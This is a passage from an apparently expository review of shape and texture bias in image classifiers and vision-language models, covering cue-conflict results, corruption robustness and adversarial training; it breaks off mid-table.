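In these comparisons, transformers usually have more elaborate training than CNNs. Kim and colleagues' standard CNNs were trained on randomly cropped photographs, while their transformers were also trained on blended or partly masked ones (mixed augmentation). Kim and colleagues therefore compare models only within each of these two groups.

But they also tested eight ResNet-50s with mixed augmentation, which allows a rough comparison. In the table, S and B mark the smaller and larger versions of each transformer. All the models were trained only on ImageNet.

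| Model | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cropping only | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, mixed augmentation (eight recipes) | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.74 |
| ViT-S | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Swin-S | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CMT-S | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The plain ViTs recognise contours far better than the basic ResNet-50 but no better than the ResNet-50s with similar training, so their advantage on this test seems to come from the training recipe. In Burgert and colleagues' removal tests, a ViT likewise performed similarly to a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe.

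Only CMT-B did better on shape than all eight of these ResNets. CMT combines convolution, which extracts local detail, with attention across the whole image, while Swin builds up from small windows to larger regions. Both have higher shape sensitivity than the plain ViTs, which Kim and colleagues attribute to better use of local features. If they are right, the best architecture for recognising shape isn't the one with the least convolution.

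The results are different on the cue-conflict images. With all 1,000 labels available, the ViTs scored 27% and 34% and the CMTs 32% and 33%. The eight ResNet-50s with mixed augmentation scored between 19% and 22% with the usual 16 categories. The difference in labels can't explain much of this gap, because switching from one set to the other changed CMT-B's score by only 3 points. Mixed augmentation doesn't explain it either, since it moves ResNet-50 slightly towards texture on these images.

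So part of the transformers' advantage in *preference* for shape seems to remain when training is similar, even though the plain ViTs have no advantage in *sensitivity* to contours. Swin doesn't share it. Its two versions scored only 21% and 24%, perhaps because its attention is restricted to windows. The advantage is also modest, since all six transformers still chose texture at least about twice as often as shape.

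### More data and larger models

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) provides a standard set of tests for comparing models with people. The set covers 17 kinds of unusual image, including the cue-conflict images, and comes with 85,120 trials from 90 people. Jaini and colleagues used 52 models from this collection as a baseline, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Most were biased towards texture. A large ViT trained on ImageNet-21K had a shape bias of 42%, double that of ResNet-50, but it still relied more on texture than on shape.

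Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, then built a ViT more than five times as large as the biggest earlier one, which had 4 billion weights. They reported that its balance of shape and texture was closer to people's than any previous model's. ViT-22B-384, one of three versions of this model, scored 87% in the comparison by Jaini and colleagues.

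This is a large rise from 42%, but the model and the number of pictures had both grown enormously, so we can't say which mattered. A larger model does not always score higher. Gavrikov and colleagues tested two relatives of CLIP from the EVA-02 family. The model with 5 billion weights scored 62% and the one with 8 billion scored 57%, although the larger model's answers matched either cue slightly more often.

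Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two newer model families. OpenCLIP was trained on 2 billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2 on 142 million pictures without captions or labels. They froze three models from each family and trained a linear classifier on top of each model to recognise the ImageNet classes. On the single-cue images, all six did significantly better with shape than with texture. On the cue-conflict images, all three DINOv2 models significantly preferred shape, but only one OpenCLIP model did.

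Kim and colleagues treat the OpenCLIP result as a failure of the cue-conflict test, because they expected these models to prefer shape. But a model can be better at recognising contours than textures and still have no clear preference when the two conflict. The linear classifier may also have contributed to the OpenCLIP result, because it was trained on ImageNet, where texture is a good guide to the class. The DINOv2 result is easier to interpret, and it shows that a model can learn to prefer shape without training on language.

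### Classifying pictures with an image generator

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, like the image generator that Doshi and colleagues used to make visual anagrams, and they have no list of classes to choose from. To make such a model classify a picture, Jaini and colleagues test which caption best helps it to repair a damaged copy. For a dog with clock texture, the procedure is as follows:

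1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Let the model remove the noise once for each category, with a caption such as "A bad photo of a dog" or "A bad photo of a clock".
3. Measure how far each repaired picture is from the original.
4. Repeat this with different amounts of noise, and choose the category with the lowest average error.

If $x$ is the original picture, $x_t$ a copy with noise level $t$, and $\tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)$ the repair made with the caption for class $y$, the answer is

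$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

The average runs over random noise $\epsilon$ and noise levels $t$ between 0 and 1. The weight $w_t = e^{-7t}$ makes errors at low noise levels count more. It is about 0.50 at $t = 0.1$ and about 0.03 at $t = 0.5$. Suppose the "dog" caption gives squared errors of 10 and 40 at these two levels, and the "clock" caption gives 12 and 60. The weighted errors add up to 6.2 for "dog" and 7.8 for "clock", so the model's answer is "dog".

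The error approximates how improbable the picture would be if the caption were true. If all the classes are equally likely beforehand, the caption that makes the picture most probable is also the most probable answer. A third generator, Parti, builds a picture piece by piece instead of using diffusion. It assigns each picture a probability directly, so it needs no added noise.

Imagen had a shape-bias score of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. These were the first models to reach the human range, which was 92% to 99% for individual people. However, they are too slow for practical classification because they have to process the picture separately for every class.

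Jaini and colleagues noticed that the repaired pictures usually lacked the original's texture. They suggest that learning to remove noise makes a model concentrate on coarse structure, because noise hides fine detail first. Among the models they compared, those better at recognising blurred pictures also tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.59).

To test the explanation, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with the same kind of noise. They report that its score rose from 21% to 78%, but the 78% comes from test pictures that also had noise added. On the normal cue-conflict images, the network scored 57%. Training still had a big effect, but the remaining 21 points came from changing the test, and noise in a test picture hides texture from any model. Gavrikov and colleagues raised a vision-language model's score from 59% to nearly 90% by adding noise to the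 images, with no extra training.

Diffusion can't be the whole explanation either, because Parti scored 92% without it. Low resolution may have raised Imagen's score, since it received the pictures at 64 × 64 pixels, which removes much of the fine texture. But Stable Diffusion received them at 512 × 512 and still scored 93%.

Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in size, training data and language component. Like CLIP, all three generators learned from captions, so CLIP should be a fairer comparison than ResNet-50. But CLIP's score in their study depends heavily on the wording, rising from 57% with 80 different captions per class to 80% with a single caption. The generators lead that higher score by only 12 to 19 points.

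It is unclear why the wording mattered so much. Gavrikov and colleagues also compared 80 captions with a single caption and with the bare class name, and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored between 60% and 61% with all three. The two studies used different single captions, "a photo of a" in one and probably "a bad photo of a" in the other, but that seems a small change to explain 20 points.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) gives a more controlled test of generative training. Its hybrid models learn both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is, and a weight α sets how much the second task counts. Shape bias rose steadily with α, to almost 70% in the best hybrids, which is well above AlexNet and ResNet-50 but well below Imagen. This result makes it much more likely that generative training itself favours shape, because the comparison doesn't rely on models from different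 laboratories with different data.

The researchers also used each model to adjust the test pictures in small, partly random steps towards pictures to which it assigned a higher probability. This raised the shape bias of hybrids with α of at least 0.3 but made almost no difference at α = 0, where the model had only learned to classify. Shape bias therefore depends on how a model reaches its answer as well as on how it was trained. That may be why BigBiGAN, which also learns to generate pictures, had a shape bias of only 32% when Hermann, Chen and Kornblith retrained its upper layers as an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

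A human level of shape bias doesn't guarantee that these models make errors on the same images as people. Averaged over the 17 kinds of image, error consistency with people (kappa) was 0.31 for Imagen and 0.23 for Parti. CLIP with 80 captions reached 0.28, although its shape-bias score was 35 points below Parti's.

### What language supervision changes

CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. It classifies a picture by converting the picture and each class name into lists of numbers, then picking the class whose list is most similar to the picture's. Captions often name an object without describing its surface, so we might expect this training to favour shape.

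Learning from captions isn't enough to make a model favor shape over texture. Gavrikov and colleagues measured a shape bias of 60% for CLIP ViT-L/14, but 21% for CLIP ResNet-50 and 25% for CLIP ResNet-101. The CLIP ResNet-50 score is slightly below that of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. Captions might increase shape bias more in a transformer than in a CNN, but ViT-L/14 is also much larger than ResNet-50, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to attention.

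CLIP's preference for shape is also easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the shape-bias score of a high-resolution CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 60% to 32%. The share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed (84% before and 83% after), but shape answers dropped from about 50% of all answers to 27%, and texture answers rose from 34% to 56%. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is further evidence that the ImageNet task encourages the use of texture.

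### Vision-language models and their image encoders

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder, often CLIP, to a language model that generates an answer. Gavrikov and colleagues tested 23 of these models, all from 2023 and early 2024. These models' scores can't be used to predict those of multimodal systems from late 2026, which are several generations newer.

The researchers used two tasks. In question answering, the model chose the category that best described the picture from a list of the 16 categories. In captioning, it described the picture briefly in its own words, and a separate language tool then found the category name closest in meaning to the description.

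Of the 19 models that followed the instructions for question answering, 18 chose shape more often than texture. The average score was 61.6%, compared with 63.9% for the same models in captioning. The table shows some of the results, along with the score of each model's own encoder where the researchers measured it.

| Model | Question answering | Captioning | Its image encoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
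| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 67.7% | 66.4% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 73.2% | – |
| LLaVA v1.5 13B | 64.1% | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 63.2% | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 64.0% | 59.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0% | 66.2% | 59.8% |
| Emu2-Chat | 52.9% | 59.6% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4V (preview) | 47.9% | 53.6% | – |

The captioning scores are less reliable because many captions, including 60% of GPT-4V's, didn't mention any of the 16 categories. Excluding these captions raised GPT-4V's score from 53.6% to 62.9%. GPT-4V also refused to answer about a tenth of the questions.

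Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that vision-language models lean towards shape more than "pure vision models". That is true if we compare them with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose the shape category for about 61% of pictures and the texture category for 28%, while ResNet-50 chose shape for 15% and texture for 52%.

However, the vision-language models show no general shift in shape bias relative to their own encoders. In question answering, five of the 11 models scored higher than their encoder and six scored lower. The average difference is almost exactly zero, and only four of the individual differences are statistically significant, two in each direction. The shape preference seems to come mostly from encoders like CLIP, and attaching a language model changes it unpredictably by a few points.

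InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B had the largest increase in shape bias, scoring 7 points higher than its encoder, even though its shape answers fell from about 58% to 53% of pictures. The score rose because its texture answers fell further, from 29% to 19%.

The language models also had little effect in other comparisons. Larger language models did not consistently raise or lower shape bias. LLaVA v1.5 is trained in two stages. The first adjusts only the connection between the encoder and the language model, and the second also adjusts the language model. Shape bias in the captioning task was 61.8% after the first stage and 61.4% after the second. Two versions of LLaVA with additional training on human feedback scored about the same as the standard versions.

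The language model does affect individual answers. The models' errors agreed only partly with those of their encoders, with kappas between 0.51 and 0.79. In the three models where Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect the probabilities, nearly all the probability went to a single category. LLaVA-NeXT 7B's two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture category in only 17.7% of cases.

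They infer that the language model discards one of the cues. That may be too strong, since a low probability in the output doesn't mean the information has disappeared from the model. Asking the model about the other cue is a better test.

### Changing the answer with a prompt

Replacing the neutral question with "Identify the primary texture in the image" usually lowered the shape-bias score, while "Identify the primary shape in the image" often made little difference. Synonyms such as "outline" or "surface" could also shift the answers, which suggests that the models were responding to the meaning of the words. "Pattern", which a thesaurus lists as a synonym for both "shape" and "texture", pushed the answers towards texture.

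The researchers then used another language model to search for more effective prompts. It generated an instruction, received the resulting shape-bias score and accuracy, and used them to generate another. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the prompts found this way gave scores from 49% to 72%. The neutral prompt gave 68%, so prompting could lower the score by about 19 points but raise it by only about 4. Accuracy hardly changed, so the best texture prompts must have replaced shape answers with texture answers. The model therefore had information about texture even when it answered by shape.

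The search used the same pictures as the final measurement, so it may have found wordings that happen to suit those pictures, and the range might be narrower on new ones. However, Gavrikov and colleagues point out that a better search might find stronger prompts.

Altering the images changed shape bias much more than altering the prompts did. Adding noise raised InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias to 92%, and shuffling small tiles of the image lowered it to 6%. Both changes also reduced accuracy because, unlike a change of prompt, they destroy information in the image.

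Gavrikov and colleagues compare the effect of prompts with that of the instructions in the original human experiment, where people who tried to name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%. The two effects may be only superficially similar, because people may not have seen the textures clearly enough to follow the instruction. InternVL-Chat 1.1 could evidently recognise many of the textures, but even the best prompt only brought it to an even split between shape and texture.

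## Whether a stronger shape bias helps on corrupted and shifted images

A classifier that recognises a truck in a clear photograph may fail when it is snowing, when the camera is out of focus, or when the truck is a drawing. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust to distorted images, and other researchers have extended the idea to new kinds of picture. The reasoning has three steps:

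1. Corruptions such as noise and snow, and changes such as a switch from photographs to drawings, damage an object's texture more than its shape.
2. A network with a higher shape-bias score relies more on shape.
3. A network with a higher shape-bias score therefore loses less accuracy on such images.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning explains why people cope so well with distorted pictures. But a higher shape-bias score may not mean that a network relies more on shape, because the score can also rise when the network gets worse at using texture. Even if high-scoring networks are more robust, their shape bias need not be the cause, because a training method could raise the score and improve robustness in two separate ways.

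### Distorted photographs

The first evidence came from distortions that the same group had already used to compare networks with people, including random noise, reduced contrast, filters that remove either coarse structure or fine detail, and "eidolon" distortions, which push small parts of the picture out of place. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted copy of ImageNet, was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on intact pictures but more accurate on almost all the distorted ones. This is impressive because it hadn't been trained on any of these distortions, and training on one distortion often doesn't help with another, as happened with the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise.

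The exception was blurring, which removes fine detail. This is a problem for the argument because blur wipes out fur and brickwork but leaves the large outline, so it should favour a shape-based network more than any other distortion does. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the stylized network relies on sharp edges. If they are right, blur damages the contours this network uses, and whether a corruption "spares shape" depends on which shape information a network has learned to use.

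### Reading the ImageNet-C results

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, is a larger test with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. For each corruption *c*, the corruption error compares a network's error rates *E* with those of AlexNet, added up over the severities *s*:

$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

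If a network misclassifies 60% of the noisy pictures on average and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the network's corruption error for noise is 75. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions.

The table lists the errors and shape-bias scores of four ResNet-50s. Kim and colleagues measured the shape-bias scores in the bottom two rows. The last four columns show the average of the published errors within each group of corruptions. "Weather" includes changes in brightness, and "digital" covers contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression.

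| Training | Shape-bias score | Mean corruption error | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22% | 76.7 | 81 | 80 | 69 | 77 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 77.3 | 72 | 86 | 73 | 77 |
| Both together | 37% | 69.3 | 67 | 75 | 65 | 69 |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 23% | 73.8 | 77 | 78 | 67 | 74 |

Geirhos and colleagues emphasise the network trained on both datasets, which had lower errors than the ordinary network on 13 of the 15 corruptions. The shape-bias scores don't explain this improvement. The network with by far the highest score does no better overall than the ordinary one, and the network in the bottom row has almost the same score as the ordinary one but an error 2.9 points lower.

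The network trained only on stylized images loses less accuracy on corrupted pictures than the ordinary network does, as the argument predicts. It scores 60.2% on intact photographs, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, and the two are almost level on corrupted pictures. But it also has less accuracy to lose because it starts lower, and for someone who needs to recognise a truck in snow, the final accuracy matters, not the size of the drop.

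The stylized network's lower accuracy on ordinary images also explains some of the results for single corruptions. Changing the brightness leaves a picture largely intact, so the error on this test mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, and the stylized network's error is much higher (79.0, against 56.6 for the ordinary network). Its gains on noise are harder to dismiss, since it beats the ordinary network by about 9 points despite its lower ordinary accuracy. On blur, its lower ordinary accuracy and its reliance on sharp edges probably both add to its error.

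A defender of the argument could replace the shape-bias score with Kim and colleagues' shape sensitivity, which measures how well a network recognises objects from contours alone. This measure fits the argument better, because corruption error falls as shape sensitivity rises from 0.56 for the ordinary network to 0.68 for the one in the bottom row and 0.73 for the one trained on both datasets. However, these are only three networks, and training on thousands of strange-looking pictures might separately improve a network's recognition of white line drawings and of noisy photographs.

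### Shape without stylization

Stylized training makes texture useless as a clue to the class, but it also shows the network objects in a wide variety of colours and brushstrokes. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*. If shape bias causes the gain in robustness, strengthening it without any painting styles should improve robustness too.

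They used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18. With a trained edge detector, they turned each photograph into a black-and-white edge map, which keeps the contours but has no texture or style. They also repainted the edge maps in the styles of paintings, and blended these stylized edge maps half and half with the original photographs. They trained each network first on one kind of altered picture, then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs.

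All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in ordinary accuracy can't explain these results, though they could explain those for the four ResNet-50s. The table shows the networks' answers to 100 cue-conflict images, the shape-bias scores calculated from those answers, and the average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
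|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. Training on repainted versions of the same edge maps raised that accuracy by almost 10 points. The network trained on blended pictures had the highest accuracy, although it gave fewer shape answers than any other network except the ordinary one. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization is a strong form of data augmentation, and that the increase in shape bias is mostly an unrelated by-product.

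They measure shape bias by the number of shape answers, and their claim that edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than stylized photographs (46 against 34) depends on that choice. The usual score reverses the order because the network trained on stylized photographs almost never answers by texture. The main conclusion holds by either measure. Training on edge maps made the network much more shape-biased than an ordinary network without making it more robust, and the most robust network was less shape-biased than four of the other five.

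The table gives the number of shape answers out of 400 conflict images and the accuracy on corrupted images. The conflict images come from only five categories, so small differences between the shape scores mean little. But the result for edge maps is reliable, because Mummadi and colleagues repeated it with other networks.

| Network | Shape answers, ordinary training | Shape answers, edge maps | Corrupted pictures, ordinary training | Corrupted pictures, edge maps |
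|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch normalisation | 58 | 128 | 57.8% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 164 | 58.0% | 52.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55 | 167 | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 90 | 160 | 56.5% | 56.0% |

With 200 classes instead of 20, networks trained on edge maps and then on stylized photographs gave more shape answers than networks trained on stylized photographs alone (337 against 273 out of 880), but they were less accurate on corrupted images (47.7% against 52.4%).

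In the last stage of training, mistakes on stylized photographs counted as much as mistakes on ordinary photographs, but mistakes on edge maps counted only a hundredth as much, because a higher weight reduced ordinary accuracy. This difference in weight could partly explain the gap between stylized photographs and edge maps. Stylized and plain edge maps had the same low weight, so the 10-point gain from adding styles to edge maps is a fairer comparison.

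Edge maps may also teach an especially fragile use of shape. A network that has learned to rely on thin, clean lines could easily make mistakes when noise adds false edges or blur weakens real ones. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust, but it can't rule out that another way of using shape, perhaps one that depends on large and stable parts of the outline, would help.

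### Robust features that the network barely uses

Mummadi and colleagues then asked whether ordinary networks lack features that survive corruption or just give them little weight. They froze the filters of a network trained on photographs and adjusted only its normalisation layers, which set the scale and offset of each feature map. They did this separately for each corruption, using training pictures with that corruption.

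Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on images with blur, from 61.3% to 82.7% with speckle noise, and from 66.6% to 81.0% with frost. The filters stayed the same, so the network must already have had much of what it needed to classify these images. The procedure isn't a practical defence because it requires knowing the corruption in advance.

Adjusting the same layers on stylized pictures raised the number of shape answers to the conflict images from 63 to 130 out of 400. So reweighting existing features can raise shape bias, and it can also raise robustness. But these were separate adjustments on different pictures, and the experiment doesn't show that the features that help against blur are the ones that encode shape.

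### Correlations across 48 networks

A single experiment's result can depend on an unusual training method, so it helps to compare many networks. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways on ImageNet alone. They kept the architecture fixed because it can affect both shape bias and robustness, which would make them correlate even if neither influenced the other. They also ran every test themselves, after finding that some published results came from inconsistent image processing.

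They measured the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy on several groups of tests. This correlation is 1 if the networks come in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are reversed. Three of the groups are relevant here:

- ordinary recognition, using ImageNet's own test pictures, a corrected version of their labels, and ImageNet v2, a set of photographs collected a decade later by the same method,
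- robustness, using ImageNet-C, a second set of ten corruptions, and ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard for networks to classify,
- changed concepts, using sketches, the artistic and other renditions in ImageNet-R, and Stylized-ImageNet.

Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with ordinary recognition. Among networks without adversarial training, it had no significant correlation with robustness and a moderate positive correlation with performance on changed concepts. Adversarially trained networks followed a different pattern, with accuracy first rising and then falling as shape bias increased.

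The positive result makes sense, since a sketch of a cat lacks the texture of fur. But it may be inflated, because one of the three tests in that group is Stylized-ImageNet. Its images and the cue-conflict images are both made with style transfer, so a network that has learned to ignore repainted surfaces should do well on both. Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet was only weakly related to accuracy on most of the other tests, which makes it a poor predictor of how well a network handles other unfamiliar images.

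ImageNet-A is the closest of these tests to everyday use because its photographs are unaltered. Only strongly texture-biased networks improved significantly on it, but more texture bias isn't necessarily better. The network with the lowest shape-bias score, 13%, did 10.4% worse than the best one, which scored 17% for shape bias. Both used modern training recipes, and Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of about 19% for both, so the difference between their scores may not be meaningful.

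Gavrikov and Keuper also tested whether relying on fine detail hurts networks. They filtered out the coarse structure of the test pictures, leaving images that look like noise to people, and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. Networks that could use some of this fine detail tended to do better on ordinary, corrupted and conceptually changed pictures, which is the opposite of what we would expect if networks became robust by giving up fine detail. However, the benefit levelled off or even reversed after a certain point, and no network could classify more than about 9% of the pictures from fine detail alone.

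Ordinary accuracy predicted the results much better than shape bias did, with an average correlation of 0.79 across the tests other than Stylized-ImageNet and adversarial attacks. Another network, trained without labels on about 100 million additional photographs, generally did better than the standard ResNet-50, though both had a shape-bias score of 21%. Generalisation can evidently improve without any change in shape bias.

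These results are correlations, so they can't show that shape bias has no effect. A training method might help by strengthening the network's use of shape but cancel that benefit by damaging another useful feature. Still, the results show that a developer can't use the shape-bias score to choose the network that will perform best in bad weather or with a new camera.

*Edges to Shapes to Concepts* (2023) reports the opposite pattern, a very strong correlation between shape sensitivity and robustness. The paper proposes a training method that lays an object's edge map over a shuffled photograph, so the network must distinguish the object's contours from irrelevant ones. The disagreement may come from the choice of networks, since the paper compares various models with a range of architectures. A newer or larger architecture could be both more sensitive to shape and more robust to corruption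 for unrelated reasons. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many correlations disappeared when they kept the architecture fixed.

### Sketches and artwork

The evidence that a stronger shape bias itself improves accuracy is much better for sketches and artwork than for noise and blur. Li, Yu and colleagues trained networks on images that combined the shape of one photograph with the texture of another. Accuracy on sketches and artwork rose by about 4 points when the labels matched the shapes, but hardly at all when they matched the textures.

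The texture-labelled network is the control missing from a comparison between stylized and ordinary training. The result suggests that learning to classify images by shape helps slightly when the usual texture is missing.

It also fits the first step of the argument, because a pencil sketch removes texture and keeps shape almost by definition. But a snowstorm hides parts of the outline and adds white specks across the picture. There is no general reason to expect shape to survive every shift better than texture. If a satellite image classifier is used in a new region where the fields have different outlines but similar crops, texture may be the more reliable cue.

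A network that can use both shape and texture would therefore be safer when nobody knows which cue will fail. Li, Yu and colleagues also tried training with labels for both cues, which seems to produce such a network while keeping the gain on sketches.

### Ordinary ImageNet accuracy

Geirhos and colleagues also claim in their title that increasing shape bias improves accuracy, but the conclusions of later studies conflict. Kim and colleagues traced the conflict to whether a study varies the training or the architecture. Networks with more texture bias are more accurate on the cue-conflict test when only the training varies, while those with more shape bias are more accurate when only the architecture varies.

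Neither pattern is good evidence of a causal effect. Among their ResNet-50s, the eight trained with mixed augmentation, which blends or partly masks pictures, have accuracies of 77.5% to 80.3% and shape-bias scores of 19% to 22%. The five trained with texture distortion have accuracies of 74.2% to 78.1% and scores of 27% to 36%. Most of the eight also trained for 300 to 800 passes through the data, far longer than usual. Longer training and mixed augmentation could easily explain their higher accuracy without any effect from texture bias.

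For the 14 CNNs that Kim and colleagues list, the correlation between shape-bias score and accuracy is about 0.5. It drops to about 0.2 without the three BagNets, which can use only small image patches and are less accurate than most of the others. AlexNet also doesn't fit the pattern, since it has a higher shape-bias score than VGG-19 (26% against 15%) but is much less accurate (57% against 74%).

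Results are more consistent on REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues' benchmark of single-cue images, where a stronger preference for shape goes with higher accuracy in both kinds of comparison. Accuracy also rises with sensitivity to shape and with sensitivity to texture when only the training varies, and among the large OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models. Across CNN architectures, however, higher sensitivity to one cue goes with lower sensitivity to the other.

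Kim and colleagues conclude that a preference for shape contributes more to performance than a preference for texture. Their data support a weaker claim because their comparison, like the ones it replaces, doesn't separate the effect of recognising these cues well from the effect of training. Long training with blended images produces the most accurate ResNet-50s and also makes them better at recognising contours and textures. Their skill with both cues may contribute to their accuracy, or may just be another result of better training.

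Kim and colleagues' test of quantisation at least changes one thing at a time. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory but loses precision. As they reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ImageNet fell, but the cue-conflict score rose. Tests on single-cue images showed that the networks were getting worse at recognising both shape and texture. A network's shape-bias score can therefore rise while its recognition gets worse overall.

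## Shape bias and adversarial attack

An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered to fool a particular network, usually so slightly that people don't notice. Geirhos and colleagues linked shape bias to robustness against distortions such as snow and sensor noise, which aren't aimed at any particular network, and not to robustness against attacks. But networks trained to withstand attacks turned out to have high shape-bias scores, which raised the question of whether shape bias itself offers any protection against them.

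The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered pictures. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ to picture $x$ that gives the network $f$ the largest error $\ell$ on the correct label $y$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that worst-case error. The set $S$ limits the size of the change. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 4 of its 255 brightness steps. An $\ell_2$ limit of $\epsilon$ caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels by a lot or all of them slightly. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, $\epsilon = 3$ allows every value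 to change by about two brightness steps.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the worst-case change to a picture by taking small steps that increase the network's error and scaling the total change back whenever it exceeds a set limit. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen attacked a ResNet-50 with PGD, using seven steps and $\epsilon = 3$. Its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 0.35%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 36.1% accurate under the same attack, but only 57.9% accurate on intact pictures.

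### Does adversarial training raise shape bias?

Chen and colleagues report that adversarial training raised the shape bias score from 22% to 70% for ResNet-50, from 25% to 66% for GoogLeNet and from 26% to 65% for AlexNet.

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, counted shape answers as a share of all the hybrids, including those where the network's answer matched neither shape nor texture. They also tested the networks on pictures with little or no normal texture. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 and a small transformer, XCiT-S12.

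| | Hybrids: shape answers | Silhouettes | Edge drawings | Stylized pictures | Altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 17.4% | 48.1% | 23.8% | 34.4% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 44.0% | 60.6% | 25.6% | 41.8% | 32.1% |
| XCiT-S12, ordinary | 25.6% | 61.9% | 37.5% | 57.8% | 98.9% |
| XCiT-S12, adversarial | 46.8% | 63.8% | 31.9% | 48.8% | 47.6% |

ResNet-50 gave more than twice as many shape answers, so its higher score isn't due only to fewer texture answers. On single-cue images, it recognised 20 more of the 160 silhouettes but only three more of the 160 edge drawings. The transformer gave many more shape answers to the hybrids but got worse at recognising edge drawings and stylized pictures.

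Zhang and Zhu had already tested ResNet-18s on stylized pictures. Because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, their control was an underfitted network that was about as inaccurate on intact pictures as the adversarially trained ones but had never trained on attacks. They scored each network only on stylized copies of pictures it had classified correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes, the ordinary network recognised 7.3% of the stylized copies, the underfitted one 7.2%, and the PGD-trained ones 18% to 21%. The gain was smaller on Caltech-256, another collection of object photographs, where the ordinary network recognised 16.8% and the PGD-trained ones 20% to 23%.

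Shuffling the tiles of a picture also reduces the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than that of ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues found that their adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 34% of shuffled pictures correctly, compared with 58% for the ordinary one. They take this as further evidence of reliance on shape. The difference could also reflect a greater sensitivity to the cuts between tiles, since Doshi and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly improved CNNs' use of arrangement on visual anagrams. Lu and colleagues also found that the features of an adversarially trained network, like those of an ordinary one, grouped pictures mainly by scene rather than by the abstract shape that the scene's elements formed.

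### A higher score without better shape recognition

Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with an ordinary one. Their shape preference differed significantly from the ordinary network's on the cue-conflict images (p = 5.19 × 10⁻⁵), but not on the single-cue images of REFINED-BIAS (p = 0.489). The table shows the ordinary network and five trained under $\ell_2$ limits, with the single-cue preference calculated from the two sensitivities.

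| $\ell_2$ limit in training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Single-cue shape preference | Cue-conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.50 | 22% |
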